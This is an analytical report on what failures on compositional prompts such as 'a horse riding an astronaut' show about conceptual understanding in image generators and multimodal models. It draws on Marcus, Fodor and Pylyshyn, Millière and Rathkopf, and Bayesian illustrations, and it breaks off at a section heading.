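# What failures on simple compositional prompts show about conceptual understanding in AI models

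## What the dispute is about

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. When people typed "an astronaut riding a horse" into the models that became famous in 2022, they got what they asked for. When they typed "a horse riding an astronaut", they mostly got the astronaut on top again. Anyone who understands one of these sentences understands the other, since the words and the grammar are the same. Yet the models that failed on the reversal could handle requests that look far harder. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) introduced Google's model Imagen with pictures that included a beam of light falling on an easel that holds a Rembrandt painting of a raccoon. The paper also listed "A horse riding an astronaut" in a category of test prompts on which both Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 struggled.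 The puzzle is how one system can draw the raccoon painting but not the horse riding an astronaut, and what that shows about its grasp of horses, astronauts and riding.

Some researchers take such errors as proof that the models lack the concepts involved or cannot combine them. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, describe the usual suspicion, which is that the models fall back on scenes familiar from training instead of building new scenes out of parts. Others reply that the models have the concepts, and that the errors come from the link between wording and output, or from the test.

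Newer systems have made the original example somewhat less persuasive. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. But *CoBind* (2026) reports that current models still make systematic errors when a prompt combines several entities, each with its own attributes and relations. In this report, "understanding" means an ability to use concepts, and whether a model has it implies nothing about whether the model has conscious experience.

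### From words to output

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. Imagen is a convenient example because its parts are distinct. Its text encoder, T5-XXL, is a language model trained only on text. It converts the prompt into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each word or piece of a word. A separate drawing network was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures with noise added, and learned to estimate the clean picture underneath. To make a new picture, it starts from a 64-by-64 grid of random noise. At each step, the network estimates the clean picture and the program removes a little noise, until a picture is left. The text vectors enter at every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that can weight the words differently for each region of the picture. Two further diffusion models enlarge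 the result to 1024 by 1024 pixels.

The strength of the text's influence is adjustable. At each pass the network estimates the noise twice, once with the text $c$ and once without it, and the program combines the two estimates:

$$w\,\epsilon(z, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(z)$$

Here $z$ is the noisy picture and $w$ is the guidance weight. At $w=1$, only the estimate with the text is used. Larger values push the picture further from what the network would have drawn without a prompt. Saharia and colleagues found that raising the weight improves the match to the prompt but, past a point, makes the picture look worse. But guidance can only amplify what the text vectors already convey. If the vectors for "a horse riding an astronaut" carry little about who rides whom, raising $w$ makes the horse and the astronaut more prominent but doesn't change which one is riding.

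So a failure can arise in reading the text, linking text to image, or drawing. The vectors for the two sentences may hardly differ, in which case no later stage can recover the difference. They may differ in a way that the drawing network never learned to use. Or the network may be unable to draw a horse on a person's back, however clearly the text describes it. Saharia and colleagues found some evidence that reading matters when they compared T5-XXL with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images. The two did about equally well on everyday captions, but on a set of 200 deliberately difficult prompts, human raters preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL in all 11 categories.

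Current systems often rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate "prompt enhancer" that makes the request longer and more explicit. A multimodal language model then processes the rewritten prompt, a diffusion network removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. *Lens* (2026) describes a system with a similar rewriting stage. This complicates the evidence, because a success may be due to the rewriter rather than the model that generates the image. DALL-E 3 may also revise prompts by default, so when Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, they had to instruct it to leave each prompt unchanged, check the prompt it had used, and try again until that prompt was identical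 to the original.

A dual encoder scores how well an image and a text match, but does not generate images. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network for images and another for texts. Each produces a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and adjusts both networks so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs score low. CLIP's batch size was 32,768, which gives just over a billion mismatched pairs per batch.

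The task is to match each image with its whole text, without predicting the text's exact words. Radford and colleagues chose it for efficiency. A network that predicted the exact words of captions learned to recognise object classes three times more slowly than one that predicted the words in no particular order, and matching whole texts brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency. But this task probably teaches the model little about word order. A batch will hardly ever contain both "an astronaut riding a horse" and its reversal, so training seldom penalises a text vector that records the words but not their arrangement. *ORCA* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that CLIP's text encoder behaves like a bag of words when matching images. Many image generators use the same encoder to read prompts, so their pictures can show the same weakness.

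A multimodal language model takes in images and text and writes text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model in which a vision encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A small "merger" network then compresses each two-by-two block into one vector sized for the language model, which processes the image and word vectors together and writes its answer one token at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the preceding generation, where the image vectors sit in the model's context like those of any other token. In both generations, the question reaches the language model with its word order intact, unlike in a dual encoder. Failures may instead arise because the image vectors lack the detail needed to answer the question (in the earlier generation, the vision encoder's training began with a CLIP-style objective),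 because the language model uses those vectors poorly, or because the required form of answer gets in the way.

### Composition, binding and competence

A compositional prompt is a request whose meaning depends on how its words are combined as well as on which words it contains. *T2I-CompBench++* (2023) remarks that the field has no consensus on what compositional image generation is. Benchmarks for it include colours, textures, positions and actions.

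Binding is keeping track of which property or role belongs to which object. Another of the Imagen team's prompts was "A black apple and a green backpack". A picture with a green apple and a black backpack would contain both objects and both colors but pair them wrongly. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) defines a binding failure as producing the individual concepts without tying them to the intended attributes, relations or spatial roles. In the horse-and-astronaut case, the model assigns a role to the wrong object.

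A minimal pair is two sentences or images that differ in exactly one respect, so only that respect can explain a difference in response. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives an example from linguistics, "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The astronaut sentences are not a minimal pair because they differ both in who rides and in how often people have drawn, photographed or described the scene. A model could therefore fail on the reversed sentence because of its grammar or because the scene is rare, and we cannot tell which from these two sentences alone.

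The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf adapt the distinction to language models without assuming that the models have knowledge in the human sense. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a given task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models readily allow for the first possibility but forget the second. An auxiliary factor is anything that lowers a score without being part of the ability tested. Their examples include an awkward way of asking for the answer, too little computation before the answer, and interference from another process inside the same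 network.

They are writing about language models, but image generation has an obvious candidate for interference in the tendency to produce familiar scenes. It is less obvious that this tendency should count as auxiliary. If the ability in question is to follow a prompt's grammar even when it describes an unfamiliar scene, then producing the familiar scene instead shows a lack of that ability. Much of the disagreement is about whether to classify the tendency as auxiliary or as a lack of the ability itself.

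### Three readings of a failure

On the *missing concept* reading, the model fails because it has no usable representation of the thing or relation named in the prompt. This is hard to believe for the nouns in the astronaut prompt, since the models draw horses and astronauts on request, but it is more plausible for "riding". A network could have learned what a person on an animal typically looks like without learning anything that carries over to arbitrary riders and mounts.

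On the *missing composition* reading, the model represents the parts of a prompt but cannot use the prompt's grammar to work out what the whole means. The psychologist Gary Marcus took roughly this view in *Horse rides astronaut*, a 2022 essay on Imagen, and compared what the model does to keyword matching. On the *brittle mapping* reading, the model has the concept and can combine it with others, but does so only when the prompt uses certain wordings or formats.

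The readings make different predictions.

| Reading | Rewordings | New combinations | Internal measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Synonyms do not help; spelling out the scene in other terms might | Failure wherever the concept is needed, in easy prompts too | No usable trace of the thing or relation |
| Missing composition | Help only when the new words themselves favour the right arrangement | Success follows familiarity; unusual arrangements slide back to the usual one | Traces of each part, but none of who does what to whom |
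| Brittle mapping | Several ordinary paraphrases work, without extra hints | A wording that works for one unusual pair works for others | Who does what is present inside, even when the output is wrong |

These predictions are all hard to test cleanly. If a model succeeds on "a horse on an astronaut's shoulders" but fails on "a horse riding an astronaut", we can rule out an inability to draw the scene. The result is much weaker evidence for telling missing composition from brittle mapping, because "shoulders" nearly fixes the arrangement by itself and would also help a model that only matches keywords. Different readings can also be true of different cases, even within one model. For example, a model may lack a concept for a rare tool but have only a mapping problem with "riding".

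Developers sort failures along partly similar lines. The Qwen Team has one track that supplies more training data when the model lacks knowledge, and another that improves the prompt when the model "already possesses the required capability" but misreads the instruction. A further track adjusts the model by reinforcement learning. No track is specifically for composition, so a failure to combine concepts would have to be classified as another kind of failure.

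The column on internal measurements also needs careful interpretation, although it looks the most decisive. In *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, Wu and Summa (2026) built 216 pairs of prompts, each with a common combination of attribute and object and a rare one, such as a blue pizza. They measured how far a text encoder's representation of the full phrase differed from what a simple rule predicts from "blue", "pizza" and the surrounding words. With this measure, they could tell rare from common prompts perfectly in three image generators, before image generation began. (Word frequency alone scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The measure also predicted which images would get the attribute wrong.

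A text representation that departs from the sum of its parts is unusual, but it may still contain the meaning, so finding one does not establish that the fault lies in reading the text. When Wu and Summa adjusted the representations to look more like those of ordinary prompts, colour accuracy fell. When they instead strengthened the attention paid to the colour word during drawing, accuracy rose by a little under 3 percentage points. This comparison used only six prompts, so it is weak evidence, but the argument does not depend on it.

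Even if everyone agreed on which stage causes the errors, the main dispute would remain open. Hemmat and colleagues argue that compositional errors come from a missing connection between the text encoder and the drawing network, not from poor drawing, since the individual objects come out crisp. In their account, a text encoder such as T5 preserves the structure of the sentence, but ordinary diffusion training doesn't directly reward the drawing network for matching it. They added a training signal meant to supply that connection, and scores rose most on attributes, spatial relations and scenes with several objects. The models were small, and the score they highlight on GenEval, a test of such prompts, was only 0.291 out of 1, so the diagnosis is promising but far from proved.

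Marcus had put the fault in much the same place four years earlier, after a Google scientist showed that Imagen could draw the scene if the prompt was reworded. He located it in the connection between language and images, which he said is exactly where a deep understanding of language ought to be. He argued that if a system draws a scene for one phrase but not for another sensible one, it does not understand the second phrase. A defender of brittle mapping can accept this about the phrase but deny that it applies to the concept. On this view, the system can represent a horse, an astronaut and riding, and can combine them in the unusual way, but it lacks a reliable mapping from the second phrase to that ability. Measuring where the error arises cannot settle whether that mapping is part of understanding or only a way of reaching it, because the answer depends on what having a concept requires.

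## Arguments about what a failure can show

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in 1982 that having concepts requires meeting what he called the generality constraint. If someone can think that $a$ is $F$ and that $b$ is $G$, they must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$. Suppose a person can think that a horse is tired and that an astronaut is hungry, but cannot think that a horse is hungry. On Evans's view, they don't have the concept of being hungry, only something narrower that applies to astronauts. The same reasoning extends to relations, so anyone who can think that an astronaut is riding a horse can also think that a horse is riding an astronaut.

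Read this way, the constraint is a necessary condition, so a single exception is enough to show that a system doesn't meet it. But the constraint is about which thoughts a thinker can have, so a failure on the reversed prompt counts as an exception only if nothing other than a missing thought could have spoiled the picture. Philosophers also disagree about how far the constraint reaches. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker one, on which a thinker must be able to recombine ideas over "some reasonable range" of things and properties. The horse and the astronaut probably fall within that range, since a child understands the scene at once. A defender of the models could still say that a reasonable range for a system trained on photographs leaves out scenes that nobody photographs, and it's hard to see how the constraint itself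 could settle that.

### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a related claim about how minds in fact work. They called linguistic ability systematic because the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker knows how to say in English that John loves the girl without knowing how to say that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned that way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because the two entries are unrelated.

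They explained this by arguing that speakers build sentences out of parts. Anyone who has mastered the pattern "noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase" can form both sentences about John and the girl, as well as "John loves John." Understanding also requires each word to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, which they called the principle of compositionality. They argued that thoughts behave the same way, so mental representations must also have reusable parts. The neural networks of the time linked states by strength of association and, in their view, had no such parts. They concluded that the mind is not a network of this kind, though a network could perhaps be the hardware that runs a system of symbols.

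Fodor and Pylyshyn exempted vocabulary from their claim that thought is systematic. A learner can pick up "cat" and never learn "deciduous conifer", so a failure on a rare noun has no bearing on composition. They did apply the claim to animals that lack language. They thought it would be very odd to find a creature that was "aRb sighted but bRa blind", for example one that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. They allowed exceptions for special stimuli, such as the shape of a predator, which an animal may take in as an unanalysed whole. An image generator that draws the astronaut riding the horse, even when the prompt asks for the reverse, comes close to being "aRb sighted but bRa blind". As with the predator's shape, the model may have learned the familiar scene as a single unit.

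One of their footnotes also bears on attempts to look inside a model. A network could have one feature for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one who is loved", with no internal connection between them. A researcher could tell from these features who loves whom, but having the first wouldn't help the network acquire the second. So finding "who rides whom" inside an image generator, as the brittle mapping reading predicts, wouldn't by itself show that the model can put any rider on any mount.

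Using a model's failure as evidence means reversing the argument. A system with reusable parts, and processes that use them properly, would be systematic, so a system that isn't systematic lacks either the parts or the processes. This seems right, provided that the failure is a real gap in ability. But the argument does not rule out a network succeeding on both a sentence and its reversal, just as a phrase book can contain both. It predicts patchy performance, where success on one sentence gives no reason to expect success on its reversal.

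Even a network that succeeded on every test would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, because they could reply that it had come to implement a symbol system. McLaughlin argues in *Systematicity redux* that a network theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, in which case it offers no alternative to one. Chater and Oaksford (1990) rejected the premise, pointing out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that network researchers had already made numerous attempts to give their models structured representations. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models that their designers or others had offered as meeting Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but says it was generally unclear whether they did.

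The disagreement has carried over to modern systems. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) contrasts two positions. Greff and colleagues argued in 2020 that networks fall short of human compositional ability because they cannot solve the binding problem, while Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that existing language models can already encode and process symbols. The distinction in the paper's title is useful here because a model could handle new combinations correctly without representations made of reusable parts, or have such representations and still produce the wrong output.

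### Arguments from the architecture

Some critics go further and argue that the design of these systems explains the failures. Marcus has made a version of this argument since the 1990s. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he observed that any name that can be the subject of a sentence can also be its object, and that people routinely extend such universals to unfamiliar cases. In his essay on Imagen, he applied this idea to image generators, arguing that they represent a phrase as a string of words in order, whereas linguists represent it as a tree, which groups the words and marks which noun phrase is the subject of the verb. Because no step in the process tries to derive a tree, he called it "wishful thinking" to expect the systems to be fully sensitive to grammar.

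He is right about the input, but people also hear speech one word at a time. The question is whether the network's internal vectors come to carry the information that a tree would carry. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews theoretical results for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One proof shows that they cannot handle hierarchical structure in general unless the network grows with the length of the input. Another shows that they can process it up to a fixed depth. Human sentences rarely nest very deeply, and "a horse riding an astronaut" hardly nests at all. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) reports that, in practice, GPT-4o recognises "a blonky gravimin" as a noun phrase, although both content words are invented.

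So a network without an explicit tree can still use grammar, but it isn't guaranteed to, because it has to learn grammar from training. CLIP's training teaches little grammar, and training on ordinary prose teaches much more. Marcus's argument is therefore more useful for predicting where failures will be common than for determining what networks can do.

Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, make a stronger claim. They call continuous attention "fundamentally unsuitable for discrete logic". Attention mixes information from different words in varying proportions, whereas a request for exactly three apples and no flowers is either met or not. Nothing in the mechanism counts objects one by one. In the benchmarks they survey, counting errors grow faster than the number of objects requested, roughly as $n^{\beta}$ with $\beta$ between 1.2 and 1.5. They also report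 that requirements interfere with each other, and they measure the interference with a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{F_{\text{joint}}}{F_{\text{count}}\times F_{\text{space}}\times F_{\text{negation}}}$$

$\rho$ is the chance that a picture meets all the requirements together, divided by the product of the separate chances for counting, spatial layout and negation. A value of 1 means that the requirements don't affect one another. In the paper's illustration, a model that meets each requirement 70% of the time would meet all three 34% of the time if $\rho$ were 1, but with $\rho$ at about 0.58 it meets all three only about 20% of the time.

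A system that meets one requirement 70% of the time, or three at once 20% of the time, is unreliable but not incapable. The same survey also gives a rival explanation for the failures, which is that the training data contains few relevant examples. Explicit negation occurs in about 0.4% of the captions in one popular dataset and 2.5% in another, and scenes with more than five objects make up under 2% of samples. Even a network with no architectural handicap would do badly on requests it had almost never seen. Vatsa and colleagues also list partial remedies, such as penalizing miscounts during training or having a language model plan the layout before the drawing starts, which help somewhat without replacing the attention mechanism.

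They also note that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a prompt for three apples and a vase is a very small case, and the result applies to human illustrators as well. Their best evidence for a deeper limit is that larger models gained little on joint requests. The work they cite for this dates from 2023 and 2024, so it shows only what scale had achieved by then.

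### Abilities that a test can hide

Psychologists who study infants worry about mistaking a failure to perform for a lack of knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But in puppet shows, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently knew about falling but lacked the motor control to show it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should take the same care, and he draws three rules from research on image classifiers.

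The first rule is to give the machine human limits. Classifiers can seem to see very differently from people because changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a classifier mislabel it. One team passed images through a model of the human retina before the classifiers received them. To turn a cat into a dog, the altered image then had to look visibly doglike, and people who saw it briefly also took it for a dog. Another rule is to test people under the machine's constraints. Classifiers confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", but they have no option to answer "none of these". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a similar list of labels, the people's choices agreed with the machines' more often than expected by chance.

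The remaining rule is to fit the task to people and machines separately. People recognise a cropped patch of a photograph well until it gets slightly too small, and then their accuracy drops sharply. Machine accuracy seemed to decline gradually when experimenters used patches selected by testing people, but it also dropped sharply when the patches were selected by testing machines.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone's example for machines is a set of nine image networks that learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the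 same. He judges this to be a deep difference. Anyone who defends image generators by appealing to fair testing has to accept that a fair test may confirm a difference there too.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of factors that can hide a language model's competence. One kind is auxiliary task demands, which are abilities a test requires beyond the one it is meant to measure. For example, a researcher might ask a model to judge a sentence instead of comparing the probabilities it assigns to different sentences. A demand counts as auxiliary only if it lowers the score and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For an image generator, the physical awkwardness of a horse on a person's back might qualify, because drawing that pose is a different skill from working out who rides whom.

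A test-time computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing the model can do before it answers. Transformers provably cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, but letting them write out intermediate steps often allows them to solve problems they otherwise fail. An image system that expands the prompt before drawing does something similar.

Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has learned a general method but another process disrupts it. The clearest case comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers found that a network could form a circuit that computes the right answer for any pair of numbers and still score badly on new pairs, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. The score rose once further training had removed the memorised answers, so the network had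 learned the general method before it performed well.

What happens inside an image generator determines whether its pull towards familiar scenes is interference of this kind. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the same parts of the system that explain its successes. If the generator has a mechanism that identifies who rides whom, and the pull towards familiar scenes overrides it, then the case resembles modular addition and the pull is auxiliary. But the same pull may have produced the success on "an astronaut riding a horse", in which case success and failure have the same cause and the test has not missed a hidden competence.

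Millière and Rathkopf also warn against what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever its method differs from the human one. A network that adds numbers by an unfamiliar but fully general method can add, unlike one that looks up memorised sums. They anticipate the objection that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, so the human method must be the standard. They reply that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking but should not be a requirement for other minds.

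This argument counts against Marcus only if he requires tree structures because people use them. If he requires them because he thinks nothing else would let a system handle every combination of rider and mount, he is asking for generality, as Millière and Rathkopf do. Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book is also a lookup table, so both sides agree that memorised cases are not enough.

### Pattern matching at greater depth

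The blogger Scott Alexander gave Marcus a different reply in a 2022 essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. Marcus had argued that GPT-3's errors showed that it had no model of the world and only matched patterns. Alexander suggested that the human ability to model the world is itself pattern matching, built up in layers until the deepest layers resemble formal reasoning. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks some component that adults have, so errors of this sort may only show that a system is at an earlier stage. He said he was "close to 50-50" on whether the theory was true, and he tested only one child.

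Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He also rejected human error as the standard, arguing that nobody should get credit for building a machine that makes arithmetic mistakes just because people make them too. Rejecting that standard is fair if the aim is to build a reliable machine, but human error is relevant to whether a system has a concept, because we credit people with concepts they sometimes misapply. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence.

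In Alexander's view, having a concept is a matter of degree, which blurs the line between lacking a concept and lacking the ability to combine concepts. A shallow pattern connects the words "astronaut", "horse" and "riding" to one familiar picture. A deeper pattern puts whatever comes before "riding" on top of whatever comes after it. But a pattern that works for anything in either position is close to what Marcus calls a rule with variables. So the two may disagree less about what understanding is than about whether more training will produce it. This fits their estimates of the chance that human-level AI would need something like Marcus's symbolic methods, which Alexander put at about 34% and Marcus at 80%.

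### Keeping competence testable

A sceptic can reasonably reply that if defenders may blame every failure on some auxiliary factor, no result can ever count against competence, and the claim that a model has a concept can't be used to predict what it will do. It is also unclear whether the distinction between competence and performance applies to models. Millière points out that many human failures come from temporary conditions, such as distraction, that an experimenter can remove. Such conditions don't explain why a model fails on the same prompt every day.

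But sceptics depend on the distinction between competence and performance too. Most people cannot understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", though it is grammatical. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory and attention, and held that the underlying competence has no upper limit. They supported this by noting that people often do better when those limits are relaxed by more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper.

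Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) didn't think that a neural network's failures could be put down to limited memory, as a conventional computer's can. A conventional computer can get more memory without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network itself. Language models that write out their working weaken this argument, since the text gives them more workspace while their weights stay the same.

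A defender can meet the sceptic's challenge by treating each auxiliary factor as a testable hypothesis. They should name the factor before running the test and find a way to remove it that doesn't also give away the answer. If the factor caused the failure, performance should then recover on new examples as well as on the original one. If it doesn't, the defender should give up that explanation, and after enough failed attempts should accept that the model probably lacks the competence.

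Looking inside the model offers a further check. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, regard a capacity as well supported when behaviour holds up under changes to the test, the relevant information is present inside the model, and the model uses that information to produce its answers. The last condition matters because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, information that researchers can decode from a network sometimes plays no significant part in what the network does.

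### An illustrative calculation

Some made-up numbers show how much a single failure should move us. Suppose that we start at even odds between missing concept and brittle mapping. The model then fails on a plainly worded prompt. Say that this had a probability of 0.95 if the concept is missing and 0.7 if the mapping is brittle. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of missing concept is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.95}{0.5\times 0.95+0.5\times 0.7}\approx 0.58$$

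The failure raises the probability that the concept is missing only from 50% to 58%, because it was likely under both readings. Suppose the model then succeeds on a reworded prompt, and that this success had a probability of 0.05 if the concept is missing and 0.6 if the mapping is brittle. The probability that the concept is missing then falls to about 10%. The success is far more informative than the failure because it was twelve times as likely if the mapping is brittle as if the concept is missing.

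That holds only if the rewording was the first one tried. Suppose someone tries 20 rewordings and reports the one that worked. If the model lacks the concept and each rewording has an independent 0.05 chance of working by luck, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will work. The probability that the model lacks the concept then falls only from 58% to about 47%.

A third reading, missing composition, can reasonably be given the same probabilities as brittle mapping if the rewording spelled out the arrangement, as "on the astronaut's shoulders" does. If each reading starts at one third, the failure and the first-try success lower missing concept to about 5% and raise the other two to about 47% each. More results of the same kind would lower missing concept further, but they could never favor one of the other two over the other, because each result multiplies both by the same number.

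To separate these explanations, we need a test for which they predict different results. "An astronaut ridden by a horse" is one candidate, since it reverses the order of the nouns and gives no hint about the pose. Suppose the probability of success is 0.5 under brittle mapping, 0.1 under missing composition and 0.05 under missing concept. A single success would raise the probability of brittle mapping to about 83% and lower that of missing composition to about 17%.

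## Single prompts tried by hand: the horse riding an astronaut and a three-year bet

Much of the public argument about image generators has been about pictures that people made by typing in a prompt and then posted. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, 2022), one of the more careful early collections, came out within weeks of OpenAI's announcement of the model in April 2022. Marcus and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tried fourteen prompts and looked at the ten pictures that the model returned for each. They tried so few because only Aaronson had access, and Marcus and Davis "didn't want to impose", as Marcus explains in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*.

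They wrote the prompts to target suspected weaknesses, so the failures don't show how well DALL-E 2 handled ordinary requests, but the kinds of error are more informative. In one prompt, a donkey and an octopus hold opposite ends of a rope, the donkey with its mouth, while a cat jumps over it. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some creature with many legs, but none got more than one of the relations right. Another prompt described a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, and one picture in ten was correct. When the prompt was for an oil painting of a couple caught in a downpour "with no umbrellas", half the pictures included an umbrella.

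DALL-E 2 produced at least one fully correct picture for 5 of the 14 prompts, but it didn't get all ten pictures right for any of them. Marcus and colleagues point out that the right measure depends on how the model is used. An illustrator can pick the best of ten, but someone who builds a safety-critical system needs the model to work every time. Neither measure is much good for judging understanding, because one correct picture in ten could be luck and one wrong picture could be a slip. A more useful measure would be how often DALL-E 2 succeeds compared with a model that ignores the prompt's grammar.

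### Imagen and the reversed prompt

When Google announced Imagen in May 2022, Saharia and colleagues credited it with "a deep level of language understanding". Marcus asked for access and got no reply, so he worked from pictures in the paper and online. Imagen's four attempts at "a horse riding an astronaut" and another model's four were all wrong. Marcus compared the prompt to the old newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it rarely happens.

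He also thought the paper reported a second example of the same problem. But Saharia and colleagues illustrate only one other prompt from this category, "A panda making latte art", and they write that Imagen often produced some pictures that matched it. So a strange scene didn't always make the model fail. A better second example came from a laboratory at Berkeley, which asked someone on the Imagen team to try a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen left out the grey cube and put the red cone on a blue cube. This is a binding failure, since the model gave the bottom block the right colour but the wrong shape.

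Marcus posted the horse example on Twitter, and several people offered explanations. The AI researcher Joscha Bach suggested, half-jokingly, that Imagen was trained on the wrong data. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, thought the model had enough common sense to reject the idea. Gaspar Begus of Berkeley wondered whether it had learned which arrangements of things are common in the world, and someone else blamed the annotations in the training data.

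Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, posted two successful pictures, made with the prompts "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" and "A horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut" (bneyshabur, 2022). He reported that adding "on back of" raised the chance of success and that with "on shoulders of" almost all the pictures were right. He thought "shoulders" worked better because it gives more of a hint, whereas people often use "on back of" for riding a horse.

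### The argument from rewording

Marcus concluded that all the earlier explanations were wrong. His argument can be set out as follows.

1. Imagen can draw a horse riding an astronaut, because it did so when Neyshabur reworded the prompt.
2. "A horse riding an astronaut" is a perfectly sensible way to ask for that picture.
3. Imagen doesn't draw the picture when someone asks for it in those words.
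4. If a system can draw a picture but doesn't do so when someone asks for it in sensible words, it doesn't understand those words.
5. So Imagen doesn't understand "a horse riding an astronaut".

The first two premises seem secure. The third has less support because it depends on a few pictures. Neyshabur wrote that the extra words "increase the chance" of success, so the plain wording may have worked occasionally.

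Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. Marcus wrote that the failure "can only have one explanation", but there is at least one other. A model might start out strongly favouring the familiar picture and treat the wording as evidence against it. In the made-up example below, the odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of the astronaut being on top, and each wording multiplies the odds that the horse is on top.

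| Wording | Multiplies the odds by | Resulting odds | Chance that the horse is on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| "riding" | 10 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| "riding on back of" | 50 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| "riding on shoulders of" | 1,000 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

This imaginary model does respond to the grammar of the plain sentence, which raises the odds of the reversed scene tenfold. It still fails about nine times in ten, and it would fail four times in a row 68% of the time. So Neyshabur's result rules out a pull towards the familiar picture that no wording can overcome, but it is consistent with a weaker form of Begus's suggestion, in which some wordings overcome the pull and others don't.

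Marcus could reply that anyone who lets expectations override a clear sentence has failed to understand it. That may be a fair use of "understand", but it would only mean that the wording doesn't reliably control the picture. The model might still make some use of who is riding whom. To find out, someone could have counted how often the plain prompt produced a horse on top of an astronaut, and how often "an astronaut riding a horse" did. A difference would have shown that word order had some effect. Neither Marcus nor Neyshabur gave such counts.

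The argument refutes one version of the missing concept reading, that Imagen lacked a usable representation of a horse, an astronaut, or a horse on top of an astronaut. If it had lacked any of these, no wording would have produced the picture. Imagen could still have lacked a general concept of riding, because "on shoulders of" describes the pose without mentioning riding.

Missing composition and brittle mapping both remain possible explanations, because a keyword matcher could also use the hint in "shoulders". Neyshabur found that "on back of" helped. If that phrase usually goes with a person on a horse, it should have pushed a keyword matcher further towards the familiar picture, so his result is some evidence that Imagen used the order of the words. The evidence would be much better if we knew how many pictures he had made with each wording.

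Marcus also argued, rightly, that the failure casts doubt on Imagen's success with "an astronaut riding a horse". A model that ignored grammar and drew the usual picture would get that prompt right, so the success is hardly evidence that Imagen uses grammar.

The same exchange happened again after DALL-E 3 and Gemini came out. This time Marcus added a bowl of cherries to the prompt to avoid wording that had already been widely discussed. His one attempt with DALL-E 3 produced no horse riding an astronaut. After many attempts, Gemini produced a set of three pictures, one of which was right. This supports premise 1 less strongly than Neyshabur's result does, because one success after so many tries might be luck, whereas Neyshabur's best wording worked almost every time.

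### A bet on five prompts

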